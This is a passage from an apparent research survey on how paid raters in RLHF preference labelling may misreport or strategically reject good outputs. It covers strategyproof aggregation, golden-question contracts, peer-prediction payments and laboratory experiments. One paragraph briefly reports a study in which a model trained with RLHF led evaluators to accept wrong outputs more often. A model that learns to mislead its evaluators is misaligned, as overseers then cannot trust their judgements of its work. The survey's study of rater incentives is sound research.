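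The trained model may also fall short of the best one. With d traits, k raters and n comparisons per rater, part of the upper limit on this shortfall is proportional to √(d/k), which shrinks as more raters join, provided that their true weights cluster around a common average. Another part is proportional to k√(d/n), so doubling the number of raters without increasing this part requires four times as many comparisons from each of them. If the traits are the thousands of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text, keeping both parts small would take an enormous amount of data. The trained model could perform better than these limits suggest, but the main text of the March 2025 version of *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contains no experiments that test this.

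*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) obtains a more reassuring result by limiting what raters can change. Raters who answer the same question the same way every time can change which option they choose, but they can't fake a stronger preference by choosing more consistently. The paper proves that RLHF then converges to a strategyproof voting-by-issues rule, which holds a separate vote on each issue. When raters are nearly consistent, the result stays close to that rule.

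Yet Rater 1 in the Borda example also changed only the direction of two choices, and still gained. Four answers were competing for one top place, so a vote on one pair affected the outcome of another. The reassuring result presumably holds only when developers can settle each issue separately.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, let the developer change how much each rater counts over time. In every round, raters report the probability that one response is better than another, and the developer trains on the weighted average. Customers then use the model, and their experience reveals which response was really better. The developer multiplies each rater's weight by

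1 − α × (the rater's average squared error)

where α controls how quickly inaccurate raters lose influence. Raters want to have as much total weight as possible over all the rounds.

Under squared error, such a rater does best by reporting honestly. If they believe a response has a 70% chance of being better, their expected squared error is 0.21 if they report 0.7 and 0.30 if they claim to be certain. For five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives an α of about 0.12. If the rater's 70% belief is accurate every time, they end up with about three times as much weight, on average, by reporting honestly as by always claiming certainty.

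Over many rounds, the developer's average error approaches that of the most accurate single rater, which doesn't happen when every rater keeps the same weight. The median protects against raters who care about the final score, but it also performs badly here because raters want the developer to select their own report. In equilibrium they all give the same number, which may not be what any of them believes.

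The proof does not cover raters with a real stake in the model, because it assumes that raters collect influence but never use it. A rater could report honestly for months to build up weight and then lie about the one kind of answer that matters to them. In the final round, weight has no future value, so it gives the rater no reason to be honest.

Weighting by accuracy also requires a correct answer to check against. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply the method to questions such as whether a road is congested, where answers can be checked later against data from California's network of nearly 40,000 road sensors. They prove that the method tolerates limited error in these checks, but say that such checks are unavailable in generic crowdsourcing like Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most preference labelling has the same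 problem, since a developer cannot later measure which of two condolence letters is better.

Their 2024 simulation used real Reddit posts but generated the raters' preferences and the correct answers at random, so it tested how the weighting works but not how people respond to it. Developers can also pay raters to be honest. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, models raters who choose how hard to work and whether to tell the truth.

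The models differ in what they assume about raters:

| Model | What the rater wants | What the rater can change | What the rater knows about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | A higher rank for a favored output | The choice in each pair | Unspecified, but the example above requires knowing the main rival |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | A model that suits their own trait weights | Every choice, and how consistently they choose | Possibly everything, since the limit on gains holds whatever others report |
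| Hao and Duan | The most weight over time | The reported probability | Not their actual preferences |

### Who could steer a model

A contractor on a large project can gain very little influence by misreporting. Suppose again that honest raters choose candid answers 80% of the time, which gives those answers a lead of 1.39. Suppose also that all raters supply the same number of labels, and that some start voting against candid answers every time.

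| Raters who always vote against candid answers | Share of votes for candid answers | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,000 | 79.9% | 1.38 |
| 50 of 1,000 | 76% | 1.15 |
| 1 of 8 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 3 of 8 | 50% | 0 |

On platforms as large as Anthropic's, one person's share could be even smaller. But a rater's influence depends on their share of the labels on the topic in question. A single rater might supply most of the comparisons on Estonian tax law, even in a project with thousands of contractors.

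Most contractors are also unlikely to know how the developer combines their labels with other people's. Rater 1 in the Borda example had to know which answer was the main rival and that C and D had no chance of winning. Always voting against a trait requires less knowledge, but it risks failing golden questions and losing the work. For someone with a thousandth of the influence, even a small risk of that probably outweighs any satisfaction from changing the model. Hao and Duan cite Mechanical Turk workers as evidence of misreporting, but those workers lied on screening questions to get better-paid tasks, not to influence a model.

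Some raters may have no opinion to promote. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Arbitrary answers can also let a smaller committed group change the result. In the example above, candid answers lose their lead if 37.5% of raters vote against them. If half of the other raters choose at random, about 23% is enough.

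A developer could check for steering by telling some raters, truthfully, that it will use their ratings only to evaluate a finished model. Raters who reject outputs to influence training would then have no reason to keep rejecting them, while those who do it for pay or to save effort would behave as before.

The models fit a small panel of experts much better, because its members may know one another's views, hold strong opinions about the subject and each supply a large share of the labels. They also fit organized groups, such as volunteers who coordinate their ratings of notes on X. However, groups can defeat protections that work against individuals, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee covers only one rater lying at a time.

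Suppose three doctors decide whether a medical chatbot should give detailed warnings and whether it should suggest home remedies. The chatbot gets each trait whose median reported value is positive. Doctor 1 values warnings at −3 and remedies at 2, Doctor 2 values warnings at 2 and remedies at −3, and Doctor 3 values each at 2. If all three report honestly, the chatbot gets both traits, which gives Doctors 1 and 2 a total of −1 each and Doctor 3 a total of 4. No doctor can do better by lying alone. But if Doctor 1 agrees to reject remedies in return for Doctor 2 rejecting warnings, both medians turn negative and the chatbot offers neither. By each rejecting a trait they like, Doctors 1 and 2 rise from −1 to 0, while Doctor 3 falls from 4 to 0.

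## Audits and payments designed to reward honest ratings

Most paid raters have more to gain from bonuses and continued work than from influencing a model, so developers can encourage honesty by changing how they audit and pay. To do this, they need to compare each rating with something, most directly a known answer.

### Golden questions as a contract

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes golden questions as part of a contract between a company and a rater. The company first announces a base payment and a bonus, and the rater then decides how carefully to work. The company can't see how careful the rater is, so it estimates this from the answers to golden questions included among the rater's tasks. The estimate is the level of care that would make those answers most probable. The rater gets the bonus if the estimate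 reaches a set threshold.

In what economists call a principal-agent model, the rater weighs expected pay against the effort of careful work, and the company weighs data quality against what it pays.

Liu, Cai and colleagues model a rater's care in two ways. In the first, the rater judges a pair properly with some probability and otherwise chooses at random. In the second, care is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater who chooses the better output 80% of the time at full care chooses it 67% of the time at half care and 50% of the time at zero. Both models describe carelessness rather than strategic rejection. Golden questions can still catch a rater who rejects good outputs on purpose, but only if they include some good outputs.

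#### Why a strategic rater changes the statistics

In an ordinary statistical test, the quantity being measured doesn't change in response to the test. If a rater always worked at the same level, somewhat above the passing threshold, each extra golden question would make the estimate of that level more precise, and the chance of failing through bad luck would fall exponentially with the number of questions.

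A strategic rater responds to the added precision by working less, because a more precise estimate lets the rater keep a narrower safety margin above the bar. The best margin for the rater shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), and the chance of failing then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

Liu, Cai and colleagues consider a case in which each golden question gives a score that varies around the rater's true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the bonus is worth about 2.5 times the effort needed to raise quality by one unit. With 100 golden questions, the rater does best by keeping their quality 0.21 above the passing score, and fails 1.6% of the time. With 400 questions, the best margin falls to 0.12, and the rater still fails 0.7% of the time. If the rater kept the 0.21 margin with 400 questions, they would fail about once in 100,000 attempts.

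The failure rate matters to the company because most people dislike risk, so raters who can work carefully and still lose the bonus want higher pay to accept the job. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the company's shortfall, compared with an ideal in which it could observe care directly, also shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Increasing the number of golden questions from 100 to 400 therefore reduces the shortfall by a factor of about 2.3.

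Paying for each correct answer works better by this measure. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies payments that rise in proportion to the share of checks a rater passes. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many checks reduce it to a quarter, and the paper proves that no other kind of contract shrinks it faster. If raters didn't mind risk, proportional pay would reach the ideal however few checks the company made. With a pass/fail bonus, though, the bar gives the company clearer control over how carefully the rater works.

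The slow rate also depends on raters being able to adjust their effort by small amounts. Frick and colleagues, whose work Liu, Wang and colleagues extend, found that the shortfall of a pass/fail bonus shrinks exponentially when raters can choose only among a few levels of effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider a continuous choice more natural for annotation, which seems right, since a rater can always read a little faster.

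### The Prolific experiment

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and participants who answered both correctly earned a bonus worth half their base payment. Participants read in the instructions that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions.

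To find the golden questions, the researchers ran an existing reward model on the dataset's test pairs and chose the two with the most certain predictions. A reward model trained on that dataset gave the preferred response in each of these pairs a probability above 0.9999. The other seven pairs were also fairly clear, with a probability above 0.9 for the response the dataset recorded as better.

Half the participants saw the two golden questions unchanged. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, as in the attention checks common in surveys. The researchers then compared how well those who passed the checks and those who failed them did on the seven ordinary questions.

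| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that golden questions are better at identifying careful raters, but the evidence is weak. The two gaps differ by about 4 points, which by a rough calculation is less than one standard error no matter how many participants passed.

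The design also cannot show whether golden questions make anyone work harder, because everyone could earn the same bonus and there was no comparison group without one. The experiment tests whether the checks sort careful raters from careless ones, not whether a bonus changes how people work, which is the subject of the contract model.

The instructed checks had a flaw directly relevant to strategic rejection. In the published version, one check told participants to select a response that explained how to humiliate an ex-partner on social media over a safer response that advised against it. To earn the bonus, participants had to reject the response that the main instructions asked them to choose. Someone who judged the pair carefully but overlooked the added sentence would fail the check.

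The real golden questions avoided this conflict, but raters could pass them without much thought. In both pairs, the safer response was the refusal, so a rater who always chose refusals would have earned the bonus and also looked careful on many of the ordinary questions.

### How the mix of audited outputs sets the incentive

Even when every mistake on a golden question carries the same penalty, raters have reason to reject good outputs if audits catch wrong acceptances more often than wrong rejections. If a developer audits 9% of bad outputs and 1% of good ones, accepting a bad output is nine times as likely to bring a penalty as rejecting a good one. By the threshold formula for unequal penalties, the rater should accept only when at least 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 90% sure that the output is good.

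Suppose a rater rightly believes that each of 1,000 outputs has an 80% chance of being good. If the rater accepts them all, 200 of the labels are wrong and the audits catch 18. If the rater rejects them all, 800 of the labels are wrong, but the audits catch only 8. Rejecting everything spares the rater ten penalties and gives the developer 600 more wrong labels.

A developer could easily create this imbalance by accident. Known failures are convenient golden questions because a bug or a false statement makes the correct rating clear. Even a set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs can be unbalanced, because the incentive depends on the fraction of all good outputs and the fraction of all bad outputs that the developer audits. The table shows four ways to choose golden questions from a pool of 1,000 outputs.

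| Pool | Golden questions | Share of bad outputs audited | Share of good outputs audited | Accept only if at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 good, 500 bad | 5 good, 45 bad | 9% | 1% | 90% sure |
| 900 good, 100 bad | 20 good, 20 bad | 20% | 2.2% | 90% sure |
| 900 good, 100 bad | 36 good, 4 bad | 4% | 4% | 50% sure |
| 500 good, 500 bad | 45 good, 5 bad | 1% | 9% | 10% sure |

Drawing golden questions at random from the pool gives equal audit rates on average and restores the 50% threshold. If few good outputs have certain answers, the developer can adjust the penalties instead. In the first row, making the penalty for wrongly rejecting a golden question nine times the penalty for wrongly accepting one has the same effect.

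In pairwise data, golden questions can also favor a trait more often than ordinary pairs do. If the refusal is the right answer in nine out of ten golden pairs that contain one, but is better in only half of such ordinary pairs, an unsure rater has reason to choose the refusal. A developer can check for this by seeing whether a simple rule, such as "choose the more cautious response", would pass most of the golden questions.

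The calculation assumes that raters know the mix or can sense it. Raters who are told about their mistakes could learn it, since they would receive many warnings about outputs they should have rejected and few about outputs they should have accepted. Raters who never get feedback can't learn it this way, so the mix may make little difference to them.

### When raters can spot the questions or dispute the answers

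Golden questions work only if raters can't identify them. A rater who recognizes them may judge them carefully and rush or misreport the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore ask for golden questions that resemble the ordinary ones. They also ask that the correct answers to the golden questions be certain.

These two requirements conflict when most of the ordinary work consists of close calls. Raters can then guess that a pair with an obvious answer is a check. More importantly for strategic rejection, they can guess that a borderline output is not a check. They can reject it without risk from the audits, whatever the mix of checks, so their verdict depends on other motives. The Prolific experiment could not reveal this problem because all nine pairs had fairly clear answers.

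If there are only a few golden questions, raters who compare notes can identify the ones that recur and share the answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite earlier research on this kind of collusion and recommend using from a few tens to a hundred golden questions. Replacing the questions regularly would also help, though someone has to establish the answer to each new one.

In preference work, the official answer is often open to dispute. Liu, Cai and colleagues give the example of two competent short essays on the history of the bed, where nobody could confidently say which is better. If 70% of honest raters agree with the official answer to each of two such questions, and the bonus requires both, a typical honest rater earns it only 49% of the time. Raters who lose bonuses this way have reason to guess what the developer wants.

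Selecting golden questions by a reward model's certainty reduces this risk. Across six preference datasets, Liu, Cai and colleagues found that the model's choice usually matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on the 10% of pairs where it was most certain. They suggest having human experts remove the remaining doubtful cases.

But this method can preserve old biases. If the raters who supplied the reward model's training data rejected candid answers to please reviewers, the reward model may score evasive answers higher with high confidence. New raters who honestly prefer candid answers would then fail the golden questions, and some would learn to reject them too. Agreement with recorded labels can't rule this out, because those labels may have the same bias. The experts who review the questions need to judge the pairs afresh, without seeing the reward model's scores.

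### Checking raters against experts and against themselves

A company can also have an expert relabel part of a rater's ordinary work. Raters then have no special questions to recognize, but an honest rater may simply disagree with the expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how much this disagreement obscures. Their rater pays attention to a share η of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. The chance that the rater and the expert agree is

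(1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how strongly opinion favors one response and how well experts share that opinion.

If 70% of raters and 70% of experts prefer the same response in every pair, c is 0.16. A fully attentive rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is attentive to 80% of pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes about 10,000 relabelled pairs, according to a standard sample-size formula.

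Real datasets contain some clearer pairs, and a better-informed auditor could learn more from them. Liu, Wang and colleagues considered the best case, an auditor who knows exactly how opinion divides on every pair, and used reward models to estimate that division in four datasets. In three of them, the auditor still needed 100 to 500 pairs to judge one rater reasonably well. They point out that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could have them do the labelling instead.

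As a cheaper alternative, they propose showing raters some pairs twice and counting how often the two answers match. In their model, an attentive rater's answers nearly always match, and an inattentive rater's match half the time by chance. If attentive answers match 99% of the time, a rater who is attentive to 80% of pairs will give matching answers 89% of the time. By the same sample-size formula, about 50 repeated pairs would distinguish that rater from a fully attentive one.

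Repeating items also avoids penalizing unusual tastes, since raters need to agree only with themselves, but it can't detect strategic rejection. A rater who rejects every candid answer to satisfy a reviewer will reject the same answers the second time. With accept/reject labels, a rater who rejects everything is perfectly consistent and scores higher than an honest rater who occasionally changes their mind. A bonus for consistency could therefore encourage raters to apply a simple rule throughout. Raters may also remember an earlier answer and repeat it without thinking.

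Liu, Wang and colleagues assume in their model that raters answer either honestly or at random, so it doesn't cover strategic rejection. Their results support using repeated pairs to check attention, but a developer worried about strategic rejection would still need golden questions or some other comparison with an outside judgement.

### Paying for comparisons when no answer is known

Peer prediction uses other raters' reports for that comparison. Most such rules assume that tasks are alike, so that a rater's reports on one task show what to expect on another. Pairwise comparisons are not alike in this way, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment on this connection between pairs.

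Three raters judge three responses to the same prompt. Rater 1 compares A with B, Rater 2 compares C with B, and Rater 3 compares C with A. Each reports whether the first response in their pair is better. Rater 1's payment is then as follows:

| Rater 1's report matches | Payment |
|---|---|
| Rater 2 only | +2 |
| Both or neither | 0 |
| Rater 3 only | −2 |

If Rater 1 thinks A is better than B, this is some evidence that A is good and B is poor, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Rater 1 should therefore expect to match Rater 2 more often than Rater 3, and so earns more by reporting honestly.

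The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if raters choose A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, they must choose A over C more often than they choose A over B or B over C. The Bradley-Terry model has this property. The proof also assumes that nobody has reason to expect one response to be better before reading them, and that all raters judge responses by the same underlying qualities.

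Suppose all six rankings of A, B and C are equally likely. Raters choose the better of two neighbors in the true ranking 70% of the time and the best over the worst 84% of the time, consistent with the Bradley-Terry formula for equal gaps in quality. When Rater 1 prefers A to B, there is about a 56.5% chance that Rater 2 prefers C to B and a 43.5% chance that Rater 3 prefers C to A. Rater 1 therefore earns 2 × (0.565 − 0.435) = 0.26 on average by reporting honestly and loses 0.26 on average by reporting the opposite. Adding 2 to every payment would ensure that no rater owes money and would leave the incentive unchanged.

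#### Agreement without information

This payment removes the simplest way to cheat an agreement rule. If everyone always picks the first response, each report matches both of the others and earns nothing. Random answers also earn nothing on average. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that, when all raters use the same strategy, no stable outcome pays more than honesty. If everyone reverses every preference, they earn as much as they would by being honest, but golden questions would quickly reveal the reversal.

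However, the proof covers only raters who report, reverse or ignore their own preferences, not raters who all judge by some other visible feature. If everyone chose the longer response, they would never disagree about the ranking, and each would earn 0.67 on average instead of 0.26. A rater who went back to judging quality would earn nothing on average if quality were unrelated to length.

If raters all believed a rumour that reviewers dislike candid answers, it could have the same effect, even if they never coordinated. Raters who all rejected the more candid response would agree more reliably than raters who judged its quality, and the payment would reward them for it. Peer prediction is therefore least dependable when a whole group has the same reason to reject good outputs.

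The payment rule can penalize honest raters with unusual tastes. If 30% of colleagues share a rater's preferences and 70% have the opposite ones, honesty in the numerical example earns 0.26 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.10 on average, and the rater earns more by rejecting the response they like. Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge that polarized preferences can break the incentive to be honest, and consider the rule better suited to questions of quality on which people broadly agree.

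The researchers tested the payment on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75% would have received a positive average payment for their real preferences, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. Replacing one person's answers with random ones also tended to reduce that person's payment. The researchers had chosen a group with fairly similar backgrounds to limit disagreement, but they report that the rule also held up in more varied groups. Because nobody in the dataset was answering for this payment, the test shows what honest people would earn but can't establish whether the payment would encourage honesty.

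#### Rankings and simpler payments

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler payment for raters who rank several responses. A rater gains a point for each pair of responses that they and another rater put in the same order, and loses a point for each pair they put in opposite orders.

When raters in a pool are strict, paying them simply for agreeing with each other favors rejecting everything. Pairwise comparisons don't favor any fixed answer if the responses appear in random order. If two raters each choose the better response 70% of the time, a rater who reports their honest choice matches the other 58% of the time, while one who reports the opposite matches 42% of the time. Asking which response is better, instead of whether a response is acceptable, can therefore remove one incentive for strategic rejection without a complicated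 payment formula.

Under these assumptions, honesty also gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given level of pay. This is useful when raters care more about staying above the minimum score for further work than about their average earnings. When raters see different sets of responses, the guarantee holds only if the developer scores each rater against one randomly chosen colleague. If the developer instead adds up scores from several colleagues who saw different sets, a rater can be less likely to receive the lowest payment by lying than by telling the truth.

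The method also works for tiers such as accept, borderline and reject if the developer fixes how many responses go in each. A rater then can't reject everything, but must reject some responses even when the whole batch is good. Those rejections show only that other responses were better, so a developer who treats the rejected responses as failures would misread honest data.

If everyone submits the responses in the order shown, they all receive full agreement pay. To prevent this, the developer can shuffle and rephrase the responses for each rater. That hides their position and exact wording, but raters could still coordinate on length or tone if the rephrasing preserves those features. In experiments on synthetic rankings and the sushi data, Chen and colleagues found that this rule's payments tracked the quality of reports better than those of the other rules they tested. They again calculated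 the payments and did not run a trial in which raters earned them.

All these guarantees assume that raters know which report pays best. A rater who is told that they earn money for matching one stranger and lose it for matching another may not know how to answer. The ranking rule is easier to explain, but telling raters that they are paid for agreeing with a colleague encourages them to guess the colleague's answer, even when honest answers earn more on average. Developers could instead tell raters that honest answers earn the most, but raters would have to trust them, and one unexplained loss might end that trust. Raters would also find it hard to notice the average advantage of 0.26 in the example, because individual payments range from −2 to +2.

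## Experiments with evaluators who gain by rejecting good work

Raters respond only to incentives they notice, so experiments are needed to test whether the theoretical models describe how people behave. Nobody appears to have published the most direct experiment, which would give raters language-model outputs of known quality, randomly vary their pay or audience, and count the good outputs each group rejects.

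The closest studies vary something other than evaluators' incentives. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), paid evaluators judged whether a model's answers and programs were correct. The pay scheme for each task stayed the same while the model changed. Evaluators made more mistakes, and accepted wrong outputs more often, when they judged the model after RLHF.

The pay for judging programs unintentionally rewarded evaluators for hiding their uncertainty. Evaluators who claimed full confidence earned $9 for a right verdict and $1 for a wrong one. Those who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and those who admitted they were unsure earned $2. An evaluator who was 60% sure could therefore expect $5.80 by claiming full confidence, $3.20 by claiming 75%, and $2 by admitting doubt. The scheme gave no reason for strategic rejection, because it paid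 the same for accepting as for rejecting.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) varied the explanations that people saw while judging AI answers, half of which were correct. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lowest when people saw arguments both for and against the answer. This measure can't detect strategic rejection. If 50 of 100 answers are correct and a rater accepts only ten of those, false trust is zero even though the rater has rejected 40 correct answers.

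### Pay for accuracy

Bonuses for good work improved quality in some experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, but not in others. In one experiment, the size of the bonus made no difference. Beck and colleagues' bonus made no consistent difference either. Bonuses may help only on tasks where trying harder leads to better answers.

In another Mechanical Turk experiment, workers judged content more accurately when researchers both asked them to think about how their peers would respond and paid them for good answers. Most of the other treatments had weak effects. In a pool of overly strict raters, though, the same combination could encourage strategic rejection.

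People also move towards their colleagues' views without being paid to. In an experiment at seven US medical schools, researchers showed 247 faculty members artificial scores attributed to other reviewers of the same research proposals. The faculty members changed their own scores 47% of the time, even though the setting was anonymous. A developer who sees raters drifting towards the consensus therefore can't assume that paying them to agree is the cause. To test this, the developer would need a comparison group that sees the same verdicts but earns nothing for matching them.

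An accuracy bonus rewards correct acceptances and correct rejections equally, so even where it works, we can learn little from it about what raters would do if one verdict were safer or better paid.

### When an evaluator can see who follows the AI

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, varied the audience instead of the pay. Almog hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork with experience in data annotation or related work. One withdrew, leaving data from 449. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". After choosing a category, the worker saw a recommendation from an AI with a disclosed accuracy of 85% and, if the two answers differed, could keep their own or switch.

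The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be invited back at double the rate, based partly on scores from a human resources (HR) specialist. For 150 workers, whom Almog chose at random, the specialist would see only their final accuracy. For the other 299, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist was instructed to predict only accuracy on the same AI-assisted task, so the stated criterion gave them no reason to reject good advice.

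The table gives the results, with 95% intervals calculated from Almog's standard errors.

| Outcome | Reliance hidden | Change when visible | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 55.3% | +0.8 points | −1.6 to +3.2 |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | −4.3 points | −7.0 to −1.6 |
| Switched, when the answers differed | 64.0% | −8.0 points | −12.3 to −3.7 |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | −2.7 points | −4.3 to −1.1 |

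When the answers differed, workers rejected the AI's recommendation 36% of the time in private and about 44% of the time when the specialist could see. If first choices were equally good in both groups, at least 2.7 of the 4.3 extra rejections per 100 images were of correct recommendations, because rejecting a wrong recommendation can't lower accuracy.

Visibility didn't make workers better at choosing which advice to follow. Almog simulated what would have happened if the private group had ignored a random 14% of the recommendations they followed. In the simulation, their gain from the AI's help fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible group's 20.3. The effect of visibility also stayed stable over the 50 images, so workers showed no sign of relaxing.

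This is the best experimental evidence that an audience can make people reject good AI answers. Both groups saw the same images and recommendations, so their private opinions should have been similar on average. But Almog didn't record how confident workers were in each answer, and being watched may have made some of them honestly trust their own judgement more.

Having an audience also explains only part of the over-rejection. A worker who followed every recommendation would have been right about 85% of the time, but the private group, whose reliance on the AI nobody was watching, was right only 79.1% of the time. That is a loss of almost six points, and accuracy fell a further 2.7 points when reliance was visible. A developer who saw only the total loss might blame strategic behavior for what was mostly overconfidence or distrust of the AI.

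#### Whether the extra rejections paid

Almog later had 93 returning workers from the visible group score 20 profiles of other workers, each showing a person's accuracy and reliance on the AI. Scorers were more likely to be matched with someone they had scored highly, and they earned more if their match did well on the second job. Each percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, while each percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36 points (standard error 0.04). The workers were right to expect people to penalize reliance, and even people who had faced the same penalty did so.

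They seem to have overreacted to it, though. If the HR specialist had scored people as these workers did, the visible group would have gained about 1.5 points on average from the drop in reliance and lost 2.7 from the drop in accuracy. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that people may reject good outputs to protect their standing even when doing so harms it.

Half of the visible group learned that the specialist already knew they had been carefully screened and had strong records on Upwork. These workers behaved just like the rest of the visible group, although Almog had expected the reassurance to reduce the effect. In a later questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

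To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose a sentence to emphasize in their public feedback on Upwork. In the private group, 11.9% chose the sentence about confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8% in the visible group, whose feedback would also disclose whether they used the AI more than average. Almog had also told the visible group that heavy reliance might worry future employers and that this sentence could help, which probably encouraged some of them to choose it.

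In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), a companion experiment with the same task on Prolific, Almog found that concern about image can reduce the use of AI advice even without financial consequences.

#### From following advice to labelling outputs

Almog's workers chose whether to follow advice, which is different from labelling it. They had already committed to an answer, so rejecting the AI's meant standing by their own, whereas a rater who fails an essay usually has no answer of their own to defend. The closest match in preference labelling is a rater whose reviewer can see how often they agree with an automated grader. Weitzner's signalling model also predicts too many overrides in that situation. Raters might similarly worry that a high acceptance rate looks timid or lazy, but Almog's experiment didn't test this.

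Visible advice can also push people towards acceptance. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone later arrested for violence is blamed less if the algorithm recommended release.

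The two results are compatible because the audiences saw different things. Almog's specialist saw each worker's overall reliance, while a judge's critics see individual decisions that turn out badly. A rater might therefore accept more borderline outputs if a grader's recorded "pass" would let them shift some of the blame for a bad one, and reject more if a reviewer tracks how often the rater follows the grader.

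### When the reviewer competes with the author

Reviewers have a more obvious reason to reject good work when its author is a rival. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) studied this conflict in the laboratory in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*. Their 144 participants drew images on a computer, submitted them to one of several exhibitions, and anonymously scored three other people's images from 0 to 10 in each round. Images with high scores went on display and earned their authors money.

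In one condition, every displayed image earned a fixed reward, so a reviewer gained nothing by keeping a rival out with a low score. In the competitive condition, the successful authors split the reward. For example, if four authors split $12, each gets $3. If one of them had kept a rival out, the remaining three would have received $4 each.

Competition led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. One of the researchers gives more detail in *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, an article for general readers in The Conversation that reports the direction of the effects but not their size. Some reviewers deliberately marked down images submitted to the same exhibition as their own. The researchers also had 620 Mechanical Turk workers, who had nothing to gain from the outcome, rate the images independently. Judging by these ratings, reviewers rejected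 many more good images when they were competing and accepted more poor ones when they were not. This suggests that competition made reviewers stricter rather than worse at recognizing quality.

Agreement fell in the game because each reviewer had different rivals and so gave unfair scores to different images. Low agreement may therefore be a sign of rivalry, but it won't help detect raters who all fear the same auditor.

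In *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*, Leek, Taub and Pineda (2011) tested the effect of making reviewers identifiable, a possible remedy for strategic rejection, with 50 members of six research laboratories at Johns Hopkins University. Each laboratory played a 40-minute game in which players answered multiple-choice questions and accepted or rejected one another's solutions. The two players with the most accepted solutions won a small prize, so every acceptance helped a rival. In three laboratories the reviewers were anonymous, and in the other three the solvers knew who had judged their work.

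Of the solutions that players rejected, 39% were correct, compared with 78% of those they accepted. Of all submissions, 62% were correct. If the same share of the reviewed solutions were correct, players rejected about 26% of the correct ones and accepted about 34% of the wrong ones. Players had a reason to reject everything, but these rates look more like ordinary error than sabotage. The game had no version without a prize for beating the others, so we can't tell how many of the false rejections came from competition.

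Naming the reviewers encouraged cooperation but made no clear difference to accuracy, which was 1% higher when reviewers were anonymous (P = 0.76). When reviewers were named, 22% of pairs of players accepted each other's work more often than average, compared with 9% when reviewers were anonymous (P = 0.018). Reviews within these cooperative pairs were 11% more accurate, but the players formed the pairs themselves, so cooperation may not have caused the higher accuracy. With only three laboratories in each condition, differences between the groups could also account for some of the results.

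When reviewers were named, each solution a player accepted increased their own next submission's chance of acceptance by about 2% (P = 0.047). Letting people see who rated their work could therefore replace the incentive for strategic rejection with an incentive to accept bad work.

Laboratory games may also exaggerate how readily people cheat. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020) used a game to collect examples of strategic ranking because many people would have graded real homework honestly for ethical reasons. Marking down a stranger's drawing in a game for money probably troubles people less than falsifying work for an employer.

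Most contractors who label preference data have no work that competes with the outputs they judge, so the experiments on rivalry apply better to experts who both write reference answers and rate the model's answers, and to raters who expect the model to replace them. Even raters who fear replacement would gain much less from one rejection, and later, than players in the art game, where one low score could keep out a rival in the same round.

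People could still reject good outputs out of fear or resentment, without calculating whether they would gain by it. Almog's experiment deliberately excludes this possibility by fixing the share of workers invited back at 30%, which gave them less reason to fear that using the AI would reduce future work. A developer could test for this by telling a random half of the raters, truthfully, that the model will take over some of their tasks, and comparing how often the two groups reject outputs that independent experts judged good.

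## How a reputation score changed ratings on X's Community Notes

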